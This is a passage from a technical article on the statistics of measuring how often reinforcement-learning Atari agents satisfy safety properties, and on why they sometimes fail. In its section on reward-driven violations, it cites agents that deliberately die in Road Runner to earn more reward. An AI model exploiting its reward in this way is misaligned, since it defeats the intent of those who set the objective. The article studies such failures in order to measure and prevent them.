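The simplest error limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For labels of 0 and 1, it is also known as the Okamoto bound, after a proof from 1959. The probability that the estimate misses the true rate by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. If we want this to be no more than $\delta$, we can solve for the number of runs:

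$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which gives 18,445 runs. At five minutes each, this is about 64 days of game time, though an emulator can play much faster than a console. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Goodall and Belardinelli use the same formula for Atari agents over much shorter stretches of play. They estimate the probability that the next few steps will be safe, and treat a state as safe enough only if the estimate exceeds the required probability by at least the margin of error. If the requirement is 95% and the margin is one percentage point, the estimate must be at least 96%. Their proof assumes that the sampled futures come from the real game, but their system samples them from a learned model of it, so the margin of error doesn't account for errors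 in the model.

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful for this purpose because it allows for any outcome between 0 and 1, while a run is either safe or unsafe. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. Suppose $k$ of $m$ runs are safe. The lower limit $L$ is the safety rate at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only $\delta/2$, and the upper limit $U$ is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would have a probability of $\delta/2$:

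$$\sum_{j=k}^{m}\binom{m}{j}L^j(1-L)^{m-j} = \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}U^j(1-U)^{m-j} = \frac{\delta}{2}$$

If every run is safe, the upper limit is 1 and the first equation reduces to $L^m = \delta/2$. If every run is unsafe, the lower limit is 0.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that 9,701 runs are enough with Clopper-Pearson for an error of one percentage point, even in the worst case, an estimate of 50%. Rates near 0% or 100% need fewer runs. The next table compares the two methods at 95% confidence, and its last row shows how much they can differ for a very safe agent.

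| Safe runs | Estimate | Clopper-Pearson interval | Hoeffding interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 73% to 98% | 65% to 100% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 88% to 100% | 75% to 100% |
| 270 of 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% | 82% to 98% |
| 2,995 of 2,995 | 100% | 99.88% to 100% | 97.5% to 100% |

Thirty sampled runs are a weak test of safety, because an agent that is safe in all of them could still be unsafe in one run out of nine.

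The 95% describes the method, not any particular interval. If many researchers tested agents this way, at least 95% of them would get an interval that contains the true rate, but none could tell from their own result whether theirs did. Budde and colleagues call a method *sound* if this guarantee holds for every possible true rate. Several popular methods only achieve 95% on average across rates, so for some agents their intervals miss the true rate more than 5% of the time.

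The best-known unsound method is the Wald interval, which many textbooks teach:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m}}$$

For 27 safe runs out of 30, the 95% normal-approximation interval runs from 79% to 101%, and its upper limit is impossible. For 30 out of 30 it runs from 100% to 100%, although 30 safe runs don't prove that the agent is always safe. Budde and colleagues show that this kind of interval can fail badly, using a small model in which a rare event determines the average. With 500 runs, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only about 39% of the time, which is also the chance of seeing an event of probability 1 in 1,000 at least once in 500 runs ($1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$). In the other 61% of cases, the event never appears and the interval is a single wrong number. The same would happen with an agent that is unsafe in one run out of a thousand.

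Such mistakes are common in specialised software too. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods that current tools use to estimate probabilities. Of the eight tools that let the user fix the number of runs in advance, five used a sound method, and three of those five used the wasteful Okamoto bound. Of the ten tools that choose the number of runs to reach a precision set by the user, only two used a sound method.

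Researchers sometimes knowingly choose an unsound method because exact bounds can be too wide to be useful. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) measures how much worse AI coding agents do when their tasks change in form but not in meaning. An exact Hoeffding margin on the average drop would be 7 to 8 points, wider than the largest average drop of 6.7 points, so the study bases its claims of significance on approximate intervals. Approximate intervals are reasonable for a difference between two rates, where exact methods are harder to apply, but they are a poor choice for a single safety rate. The usual approximations are least reliable when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, and a good agent's safety rate should be close to 1. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval is also easy to compute for a single rate.

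### When no run is unsafe

A developer often wants to show that violations are rarer than some limit, such as one run in 1,000. If the agent's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability of $m$ runs without a violation would be $0.999^m$, which falls below 5% at $m = 2{,}995$. If all 2,995 runs are safe, the developer can put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. In general, after $m$ safe runs in a row, the developer can put the failure rate below approximately $3/m$ with the same confidence.

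This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error applies to the lower limit, the one that matters here. The two-sided interval in the table applies half of that chance to the upper limit, so it would need 3,688 safe runs to support the same claim. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 1.5 million, even in its one-sided form.

An agent's failure rate has to be much lower than 1 in 1,000 for the agent to be likely to pass. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 2,995 runs. A developer can instead plan a test that allows one violation in about 4,740 runs, but has to choose between the two tests before seeing any results. For much smaller failure rates, plain sampling requires too many runs, and other methods are needed.

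### When to stop

The limits so far assume that the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance, rather than watching the results and stopping when they looked good.

If an agent has a 50% chance of being safe in each run, a researcher who plays 30 runs and then counts has a 43% chance of finding more safe runs than unsafe ones. A researcher who counts after every run and stops as soon as safe runs are ahead has an 86% chance of reporting a safe majority within 30 runs. The agent and the game are the same in both cases and every run is labelled correctly, so the difference comes from the stopping rule.

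Checking an interval repeatedly causes the same problem. A 95% interval computed after 100 runs and another computed after 200 each have at most a 5% chance of missing the true rate, but the chance that at least one misses can be higher. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, compare this practice to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". They prove that with the usual intervals, including Clopper-Pearson, someone who keeps checking forever can be certain to eventually get an interval that excludes the true rate. Most of the earlier work they reviewed on learning the probabilities of an unknown decision process had this flaw, which invalidated its proofs of correctness.

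A subtler version is to stop once the interval is narrow enough, whatever the estimate is. This can mislead even a researcher who isn't hoping for a particular answer. Intervals are narrower when the estimate is near 0 or 1, so the test tends to stop early when luck has pushed the estimate towards an extreme. If the first few runs are all safe, the Wald interval has zero width and the test could stop immediately. Budde and colleagues found that this stopping rule is unsound even with Clopper-Pearson intervals.

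In the zero-violation test, a developer can stop at the first violation without affecting the result, since the agent has already failed. But restarting the test with the same agent gives it another chance to pass by luck. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, so after 14 attempts it has a better than even chance of having passed at least once.

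The simplest remedy is to choose the number of runs beforehand. If that requires too many runs, a two-step test is also sound. The researcher uses part of the permitted error on a rough first estimate, then calculates from it how many more runs are needed. If the first step shows that the safety rate is at least 95%, about 2,500 more runs, instead of 9,701, are enough for a final error of one percentage point.

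For a yes-or-no question, Wald's sequential probability ratio test can stop after any run. Suppose we want to know whether an agent's safety rate is closer to 95% or to 90%. After $s$ safe and $u$ unsafe runs, the test computes how much more probable these results would be at 95% than at 90%:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{0.05}{0.10}\right)^{u}$$

We stop and choose the higher rate, 95%, if $\Lambda$ reaches 20, or the lower rate, 90%, if it falls to 1/20. An agent whose true rate is 90% or less has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often we check. Fifty-six safe runs in a row are enough to choose 95%, and five unsafe runs in a row are enough to choose 90%. Each unsafe run cancels out about 13 safe ones. If the true rate is between 90% and 95%, the test may give either answer, so the user has to choose two rates close enough that the difference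 between them doesn't matter.

A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every run and remains valid whenever the researcher stops. The difference from an ordinary interval is where "for every $m$" comes in the guarantee:

$$\text{ordinary interval: for every } m,\quad \Pr[\,p \in I_m\,] \ge 1-\delta$$

$$\text{confidence sequence:}\quad \Pr[\,p \in C_m \text{ for every } m\,] \ge 1-\delta$$

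In the second line, the permitted error covers the whole series of intervals at once, which allows testing to stop at any time but makes each interval wider. If it starts by giving all possible rates equal weight, one of the constructions that Kueffner and colleagues describe gives a lower limit of $(\delta/(m+1))^{1/m}$ after $m$ safe runs and no unsafe ones. After 30 safe runs at 95% confidence, this is 81%, compared with 88% for Clopper-Pearson.

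### Thirty starts and thirty draws

Giacobbe and colleagues also used 30 runs for each agent and property, but the intervals above don't apply to their results. Those runs covered all 30 no-op starts of a deterministic game, so the share of safe runs has no sampling error.

Drawing starts at random would probably have wasted some of the 30 runs, because repeating a start adds no information. Thirty random draws from 30 starts reach only about 19 different starts on average.

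Repetition can also make a result look far more precise than it is. Suppose a researcher plays each of the 30 starts 100 times and counts 2,700 safe runs out of 3,000. Clopper-Pearson would give an interval of about 89% to 91%. For those 30 starts, the interval is pointless because the rate is exactly 90%. For starts in general, it is far too narrow because the researcher has seen only 30 different games.

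The interval for 30 runs also doesn't apply if we treat the 30 starts as a sample from a larger set, such as the 500 that Hausknecht and Stone used, because the first 30 are not a random selection from the 500. They are consecutive frames within half a second of each other and may lead to very similar games. Nearly all of Giacobbe and colleagues' analyses found either 0 or 30 safe runs, which is consistent with this. To estimate the rate over all 500 starts, a researcher would need to draw starts at random from the full set or run all of them.

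### A rate belongs to a run length

The longer a run lasts, the more chances the agent has to reach an unsafe state. If the risk is the same in every five-minute stretch, whatever happened before, the probabilities multiply. An agent that is safe in 95% of five-minute runs is then safe over an hour with probability

$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

The rate over half an hour would be 74%. To reach 95% over a full hour, the agent would need a rate of about 99.6% over five minutes.

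Constant risk is only an assumption. In games that get harder as they go on, the true share of safe hour-long executions would be lower. If violations mostly happen in the opening seconds, the share would be higher, because an agent that survives the opening faces little risk afterwards. Researchers can check the assumption by recording when each violation happens.

Atari scores also depend on how long a game is allowed to run. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) notes that some studies stop a game after five minutes and others after thirty. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where the agent never dies, the longer limit gives a score about six times as high. The paper recommends removing the limit and ending a game early only if the agent goes five minutes without a reward, partly because an emulator bug can make BattleZone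 continue forever.

Their rule suits score comparisons but would be a poor choice for safety rates, because it would give more capable agents far more time in which to fail. An agent that is safe in 95% of five-minute runs has about a 0.2% chance of staying safe for ten hours, if its risk is constant. An agent that never fires or scores in Assault would be cut off after five minutes with a perfect safety record.

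A fixed time limit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because bad players lose before the limit. Suppose two agents have the same risk per minute of overheating the gun, but one usually loses all its lives within a minute and the other plays for the full five minutes. If the better player's safety rate is 95%, the worse player's will be about 99%. For properties whose violation doesn't end the game, it helps to report violations per minute of play alongside the safety rate.

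### One agent and its training algorithm

A safety rate applies to one trained network. Training the same algorithm again with a different random seed produces a different network, which may have a different rate. If half of an algorithm's agents are safe in every run and the other half are safe in none, the average safety rate is 50%, although no single agent has that rate.

More runs of the same agents do little to reduce this uncertainty. If a researcher trains $J$ agents and plays $n$ runs with each, the variance of the average safety rate is

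$$\frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{v}{Jn}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true rates between agents and $v$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over them. Say the average rate is 80% and $\tau$ is 20 points, so that $v = 0.12$. With 5 agents and 30 runs each, the standard error is 9.4 points. Increasing the number of runs to 1,000 per agent brings it down only to 9.0. Training 10 agents and playing 30 runs with each brings it down to 6.6, with 300 runs instead of 5,000. Training is of course much slower than playing, and Toromanoff and colleagues needed almost a week for each agent on each game.

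If a developer trains many agents and reports the safest one, the reported rate will tend to be too high. If 50 agents are all safe in 85% of runs and each plays 30 runs, there is about a 32% chance that at least one has a perfect record. That record would give a lower limit of 88%, which is above the true rate. For a single agent chosen in advance, the chance of this error would be under 1%. The developer can fix the problem by testing the chosen agent again on fresh runs, or by dividing the permitted error among all 50 candidates, which lowers the limit for a perfect record to 78%.

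Toromanoff and colleagues write that reporting the best policy's score is common practice and introduces statistical bias. They avoid this bias by averaging the scores of 100 consecutive games played during training. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't measure the safety rate of any one agent, because the network changes between games.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) use this distinction in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Some of their measures compare separate training runs of an algorithm, and others compare repeated games played by one trained agent. Both kinds cover dispersion (how widely the scores spread) and risk (how bad the worst scores are). They applied the measures to DQN and three of its successors on 60 Atari games, with five training runs per game. A high median score did not guarantee consistent play. Rainbow had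 a significantly better median score than IQN, but IQN did as well or better on many of the reliability measures.

Reliable training does not guarantee good agents either. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, applied these measures to agents that defend simulated computer networks, with 25 training runs for each setting and 1,000 test games for each final agent. One reward scheme, which only penalised the loss of every machine on the network, made training very steady but produced poor defenders.

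The measures of Chan and colleagues apply to scores and are less useful for safe and unsafe labels. Chan and colleagues measure dispersion with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. With labels of 0 and 1, this range is zero for any agent that is safe in more than 75% of runs, so it can't distinguish an agent that is safe 80% of the time from one that is always safe.

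Their measure of risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. If an agent's failure rate $q$ is below $\alpha$, the CVaR of its safety labels is

$$1 - \frac{q}{\alpha}$$

and otherwise it is 0. This is just the safety rate on another scale, with all agents above the cut-off lumped together. The formula that Chan and colleagues print, the average of all results at or below the $\alpha$-quantile, doesn't even do this. When $q$ is below $\alpha$, the quantile is 1, every run counts as part of the worst fraction, and the result is the ordinary average. The problem comes from ties, which are rarer among scores.

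CVaR computed on scores can reveal a danger that the average doesn't show. Of the two imaginary agents in the argument for a worst-case standard, the one with the higher average usually scores 1,000 but overheats its gun in one run out of 30. In its worst 5% of runs, it averages only 333, while the safe agent still scores 960. But the overheating affects CVaR only because it ruins the score, so if the agent still scored 1,000 when its gun overheated, its CVaR would be perfect.

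Estimating CVaR also takes many runs. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) gives sound intervals for it, based on an inequality that limits the error in the whole distribution of scores at once. With $m$ runs, up to $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$ of the distribution could lie at the lowest possible score without contradicting the data. At 95% confidence, this share stays above 5% until $m$ reaches 738. With fewer runs, the interval for the worst 5% extends down to the lowest possible score, even if the agent did well in every run. Chan and colleagues tested each finished Atari agent for 125,000 steps, which at four frames per step is enough for about 28 five-minute runs. That is far too few to put useful limits on one agent's worst results in one game, though it may be enough to rank algorithms across 60 games.

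## Why agents satisfy a property in most executions but not all

An agent that overheats its gun in one run out of ten may have learned to accept that risk in exchange for extra shots. It may also have made a mistake, or overheating may have been unavoidable in that run. The remedy depends on the cause, since changing the reward won't help if the reward already favored avoiding the violation.

Giacobbe and colleagues conjecture that the reward causes the occasional failures, because training maximises its expected value instead of guarding against the worst case. But in individual runs, they saw agents handle complex, dangerous situations correctly and then fail in simple ones, which they said might be due to insufficient training.

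### When a small risk is worth taking

Suppose a risky action gains $g$ points but has a probability $p$ of causing a violation, which costs $L$ points. An agent that maximises its expected score takes the risk whenever

$$g > pL$$

Imagine a shooting game that offers 100 chances per run to fire one more shot from a nearly overheated gun. Each shot gains 10 points and has a 0.1% chance of overheating the gun, which costs 5,000 points but doesn't end the game. The expected loss per shot is 5 points, so the best policy is to take all 100 gambles, for an average profit of 500 points per run. If the gambles are independent, the probability of a run without a violation is

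$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$$

This agent has a safety rate of about 90% even though it has made no mistakes. More training on the same reward would not make it safer. It would stop risking overheating only if the penalty for overheating were more than 10,000 points.

Common training settings make violations seem less serious than they are. Reward clipping, for example, limits the size of each reward. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the game Amidar, counting every increase in score as 1 and giving no negative rewards. When such an agent dies, it loses only the rewards it would have earned afterwards.

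Discounting reduces that loss further. Most training methods multiply a reward that is $t$ decisions away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With the common value $\gamma = 0.99$, these weights add up to 100. An agent that earns rewards at a steady pace therefore values the rest of the game at only 100 decisions' worth of reward, which is less than seven seconds of play at four frames per decision.

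Sometimes violating a property reliably earns an agent more reward. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) describes agents that learn to die on purpose in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment makes the player repeat part of Level 1, where the agent earns more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The reward clearly causes these deaths, but an agent that has learned this trick should use it in nearly every run, so its safety rate would be near zero, not 90%.

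A profitable risk can produce mixed results only if its outcome is uncertain when the agent takes it. With no-op starts, nothing in the game is random after the agent takes over, so an agent that knew the complete state and the rules would face no uncertainty and could work out whether the next shot would overheat the gun. An agent that sees only the screen can still face uncertainty if situations that look the same turn out differently.

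When Giacobbe and colleagues used a shield to block unsafe actions, agents' average rewards rose marginally. If agents had been taking risks that raised their scores, blocking violations should have lowered those rewards. The result suggests that, overall, agents committed violations because the reward gave them little reason to be safe. The average may still hide some games in which unsafe actions raise the score.

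### States the agent handles badly

An agent learns mainly from the states it reaches in its own play. If a small difference in timing takes it to a less familiar state, it may choose an unsafe action even when a safe one is available and would score more.

Witty and colleagues tested this in Amidar, where the player traces the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They wrote their own version of the game so they could edit its state. In one example, they filled in a single line segment before play began. This left the player slightly closer to finishing the level, but the agent's reward fell by about a factor of ten.

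That starting state never occurs in the normal game, so the researchers also tested states that a player can reach but the agent usually doesn't. They let the agent play for 100 to 900 steps and then made it take 10 or 20 random actions, or they had it take over partway through a game played by a person or another agent. The network consistently overestimated the reward the agent would earn from these states. On the agent's usual path, the network's errors were small and about as often too low as too high. Overestimates are a safety problem because an agent that overrates a dangerous state has no incentive to avoid it.

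More varied training helped most. An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward from the human starts as the standard agent. Longer training on the usual starts slightly reduced performance in unfamiliar states.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a broader test with HackAtari, a program that alters Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. They took agents trained on the original games, most for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and tested them on versions designed to be no harder for a person. The table gives typical scores (interquartile means) for two games. In the altered Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. In the altered Space Invaders, the player's protective shields are one or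 three pixels to the right of their original position.

| Agent | Pong | Pong, opponent stands still | Space Invaders | Shields moved 1 pixel | Shields moved 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |

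The opponent's paddle explains the Pong result. It normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can use the paddle's position to judge where the ball is. When the paddle stops moving, the agent loses that cue, even though the ball is still on the screen.

IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games with one alteration each, and the other agents trained on screen images did worse. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of the 15. The exceptions were BankHeist, whose altered version adds police cars, and MsPacman, whose altered version changes the maze.

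These experiments show that the agents' skills are narrow, but they don't show that ordinary differences between runs are enough to expose this. No-ops never move the shields in Space Invaders. The agents also scored well on the original games with sticky actions, so they could handle the noise they had trained with. A one-pixel shift made little difference to three of the five agents.

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence in *Let's Play Again*, because they changed only the random seed between runs. They trained agents on five Atari games with three algorithms (a2c, acktr and ppo2), using ten seeds for each combination of game and algorithm. Each of the 150 resulting networks then played its game 100 times.

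In Q\*bert, the score distributions of individual a2c networks had two peaks. The a2c mean of 2,425 points fell between the peaks and was among the least common scores. The standard error was 54 points. If it was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation was about 1,700 points, so a typical run scored far from the mean. The acktr and ppo2 agents did not show this pattern, so Clary and colleagues conclude that the game itself is probably not the cause.

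Space Invaders also showed two peaks, but only after the researchers pooled the ten networks, so the difference was partly between agents. In Q\*bert, the same network produced both kinds of run. This could happen if one difficult moment ended many runs early and the rest scored much more. A property that forbids dying at that moment would then have a safety rate well above 0 and well below 1.

The study measured scores, however, so a property about some other event might hold in both groups of runs. It also doesn't identify what made the runs differ. The environment had no sticky actions, so the remaining sources of variation are the starting state and the agents' sampling of actions from the probabilities that all three algorithms learn. An unlucky draw can ruin a run even if the network gives the best action the highest probability.

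### No safe action, or no sign of which one is safe

Sometimes a violation becomes unavoidable before it happens. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a state as *bad* if every policy that starts there is certain to reach an unsafe state. A *boundary state* is not bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state. The agent's last chance to stay safe is at a boundary state, which may come long before the violation.

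In Pong, for example, a player who is about to lose a point often can't reach the ball, but Saunders and colleagues note that the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Even if the last few frames offered no escape, the game made the violation unavoidable only if no policy could have stayed safe from the start of the run.

Sticky actions create states where the agent hasn't yet violated the property but no policy can guarantee that it won't. If one repeat of "fire" would overheat the gun, even the best policy is safe from there only 75% of the time. A careful agent stops firing earlier. If it stops when overheating would take ten repeats in a row, the risk is $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million. Some risk remains as long as the agent fires at all, but an agent that often overheats its gun is stopping too late.

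An agent can also fail because it can't tell which action is safe. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one Atari screen can correspond to many different states of the console's memory. Suppose two such states look identical to the agent. Moving left is safe only in the first, which occurs in 90% of runs, and moving right is safe only in the second. If the agent moves left with probability $q$, its safety rate is

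$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

The agent's best policy is to always move left, which satisfies the property in 90% of executions. Neither a different reward nor more training can improve this rate while the agent has the same information.

Whether an agent could get better information depends on the game. If an earlier frame showed a difference between the two states, an agent with a longer memory could choose correctly every time. If the states differ only in the state of a random number generator that has not yet affected the screen, even a complete recording of the game so far would not help.

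Neither problem convincingly explains why agents overheat the gun in Assault. An agent can always hold its fire, and the heat bar is on the screen. The main doubt is whether the agent receives a usable picture of the bar. The usual image preparation, described by Blüml and colleagues, turns the images grey and shrinks them to 84 by 84 pixels, which may make a thin coloured bar harder for the network to read than for a person. Even so, an agent could avoid overheating by firing less often. The violations by all seven agents therefore suggest that the cause is the reward or poor learning.

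*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* also offers evidence of avoidable mistakes, from Super Mario Bros., a later console game in which the player runs and jumps through a level. The researchers ran a search that tried actions and backed up whenever the player died, until it completed the level. The points where it backed up gave them boundary states on a route they knew could succeed, and they placed trained agents at those points. The safest agent, which could only run and jump to the right, failed about 10% of these tests, and the least safe failed about 38%.

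Most of these failures were probably errors by the agents, since the search had found a way past these positions. The tests don't show how often such errors happen in normal play, where an agent might never reach them. They also don't fully rule out the reward as a cause. Agents with higher rewards tended to fail less often (correlation −0.7), but the least safe agent kept dying even though each death carried a large penalty.

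### What the all-or-nothing results imply

Mixed results were uncommon under no-op starts, and these explanations have to be consistent with that. In most analyses by Giacobbe and colleagues, an agent was safe from all 30 starts or from none.

The gambling agent in the worked example would rarely produce such a result. If its runs were independent, the probability of 30 safe runs would be $0.905^{30}$, or about 5%, and the probability of 30 unsafe runs would be negligible. It would almost always have a mixed record, typically with about 27 safe runs. If many agents had been taking small independent risks, far more of the analyses should have been mixed.

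Some agents were unsafe from every start, so the cause must be present in every run and not depend on chance. The reward may give the agent no reason to avoid the violation, as with an agent that dies on purpose in Road Runner. The agent may lack the skill, as is likely for one that never bowls a perfect sequence of strikes. Or the property may be impossible to satisfy for a whole game.

However, the 30 starts are so close together that a gamble or a mistake may have the same outcome in all 30 runs. An agent could then have an all-or-nothing record under no-op starts and a mixed one under sticky actions. The results therefore can't rule out either gambling or poor learning as the cause of the few mixed records.

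### Retraining with a penalty

A more direct test is to retrain the agent with a penalty for each violation. If the agent was risking violations for a higher score, they should disappear once the penalty is larger than anything it could gain. Violations that persist must have another cause, such as poor learning or missing information.

Saunders and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. They defined a catastrophe in each of three games: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on Level 1 of Road Runner. A player can avoid each of these just before it happens. In the penalised version, a person blocked all catastrophes early in training. After that, the agent could cause them but lost points when it did. The penalty exceeded the agents' best score by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so an agent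 could never gain by causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, reward clipping made such a large penalty impossible.

The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the unpenalised ones, which caused more than ten thousand in each game. But the penalised agents' catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling towards zero in any of the three games. In Road Runner, the agent sometimes got stuck for a while with a policy that made it die quickly, despite the huge penalty.

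To find out why, the researchers studied a related Pong agent. It received the penalty, but a program blocked its forbidden moves. They counted how many forbidden moves the agent attempted per game, with and without further learning, and with two ways of choosing actions.

| Network during the test | Agent samples its actions | Agent takes the most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning | 0.012 | 0.079 |
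| Frozen | 0.003 | 0 |

Saunders and colleagues conclude that the network forgot to avoid the forbidden zone because, once it had learned to do so, it rarely experienced the penalty, and later updates overwrote what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave a forbidden move kept varying between about one in a billion and 0.3. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe the same pattern in simple test problems, where agents periodically return to catastrophic states after forgetting about them. Their remedy is a second model that predicts whether a catastrophe is near and penalises the agent in advance.

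Forgetting can explain why copies of an agent saved at different moments in training have very different safety rates, but not why two runs of a finished agent differ, because its weights no longer change. The bottom row of the table is more relevant to a finished agent. The frozen network's few remaining errors came from sampling its actions. It attempted a forbidden move about three times per thousand games when it sampled, and attempted none when it always took its most probable action.

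The Pong result also supports the view that the reward caused the original violations. Nothing in normal Pong discourages the player from moving to the bottom of the screen, and the frozen agent could avoid doing so completely once a penalty was added. The Road Runner result is evidence against this view, since dying already reduced the reward an agent could earn and remained a problem after the researchers penalized it much more heavily.

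Goodall and Belardinelli added a penalty to DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the game and trains the agent inside it. They tested it on five Atari games with sticky actions, using safety labels from Giacobbe and colleagues. Violations during training were lower than with standard DreamerV3 in DoubleDunk (by 59%), Seaquest (12%) and Assault (10%), but higher in Enduro (4%) and KungFuMaster (33%). There was only one training run per game, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The totals also include violations from early in training, before the agent could have learned to avoid them, so they don't measure how safe the finished agents were.

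### Replaying a failure from saved states

Another test can be run on an agent after training. ALE can save and restore the complete state of a game, so a researcher can return to any moment before a violation and look for actions that avoid it.

For a deterministic game, a researcher can step backwards from the violation and search at each point for a sequence of actions that stays safe until the end of the run. The latest point with such a sequence is the last moment when the agent could have avoided the violation. If the search covers every sequence and finds no safe one, even from the start, the violation was unavoidable. If the search finds a safe sequence, the researcher can compare its score with that of the unsafe one. If the safe sequence scores less, the reward favoured the violation. If it scores more, the agent made a mistake even when judged by score alone.

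Before attributing that mistake to the agent, the researcher should check other runs in which the agent received the same frames and took the same action, because the search has access to each action's outcome and the agent doesn't. If the action was safe in many of those runs, the agent may have made the best choice with the information it had.

The search can require a lot of computation. With 18 actions, there are about 1.9 million sequences of five decisions, although the search can stop as soon as it finds a safe one. Showing that no safe sequence exists over hundreds of frames is usually infeasible, so some violations will remain unclassified.

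With sticky actions, the same choice can turn out well or badly, so a single replay is not enough. The researcher has to run many continuations from each saved state, with fresh random seeds, to estimate the agent's chance of staying safe from there. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) does this for AI agents on software tasks, saving the state every few steps and discarding any run it can't reproduce exactly. On the Atari, an exact copy of the state would have to include the last few frames the agent saw and the last action the emulator executed.

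The chance of staying safe can fall suddenly because of bad luck, even when the agent made no mistake. Halfway through its run, the gambling agent in the worked example has 50 gambles left and a 95% chance of staying safe. If the next shot overheats the gun, that chance drops to zero, but the decision to fire lowered it by only about 0.1 percentage points, and bad luck accounts for the rest. To separate the two effects, the researcher has to estimate the chance after the agent chooses its action but before the emulator makes its random draw.

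Small effects like this are hard to measure. With 100 continuations from each of two neighbouring states, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so many apparent drops would be noise. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* warns that such false drops can make every failure look like a gradual decline. A modest number of replays can identify a single large mistake, but detecting a single 0.1% risk would take millions.

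## How the choice of randomness changes the measured rate

An agent's safety rate depends on the noise model as well as on the agent. Suppose an agent in Assault stops firing just before its gun overheats. Until the gun cools, a single extra frame of "fire" would overheat it. The agent decides at every frame and makes no mistakes, so only noise can cause a violation. The table gives the probability that the agent gets through this period without overheating the gun.

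| Noise model | Gun cools in 1 frame | Gun cools in 60 frames |
|---|---|---|
| No-op start | 100% | 100% |
| Sticky actions, stickiness 0.25 | 75% | 75% |
| Random action in 5% of frames | 97.5% | 22% |

After a no-op start, the emulator executes every action the agent chooses. Sticky actions can only repeat the previous action, so they can't cause an unwanted shot once the emulator has executed one frame without "fire". Random actions can cause one at any frame. Half of the 18 joystick actions press the fire button, so the risk is 2.5% per frame while the gun is hot, and the chance of getting through 60 hot frames without an unwanted shot is $0.975^{60} \approx 0.22$. Sticky actions are the harsher test if the gun cools quickly, and random actions are if it cools slowly. We therefore can't convert a rate measured under one noise model into a rate under another without knowing a lot about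 the game and the agent.

### Which executions should count

Researchers add noise either to reproduce the conditions the agent will face in use or to check that it responds to the screen instead of replaying a memorised sequence. Noise that suits one purpose can be unsuitable for the other. For example, if an agent will only ever play in an emulator that always starts in the same state, its one deterministic run is the only execution that matters in use, but that run is a poor test of whether the agent can respond to the screen.

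The main argument for no-op starts is that they leave the agent in full control, so if the gun overheats, the agent's own choices led to it. But the game is deterministic after the start, so an agent could memorise a safe sequence for each of 30 starts and have a safety rate of 100%. That rate would be correct for those starts, but we could infer almost nothing from it about others.

Human starts cover more varied situations, but they leave the agent less time to break a safety property. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) started agents from 100 points in human games and stopped each game after 30 minutes, including the time the person had played.

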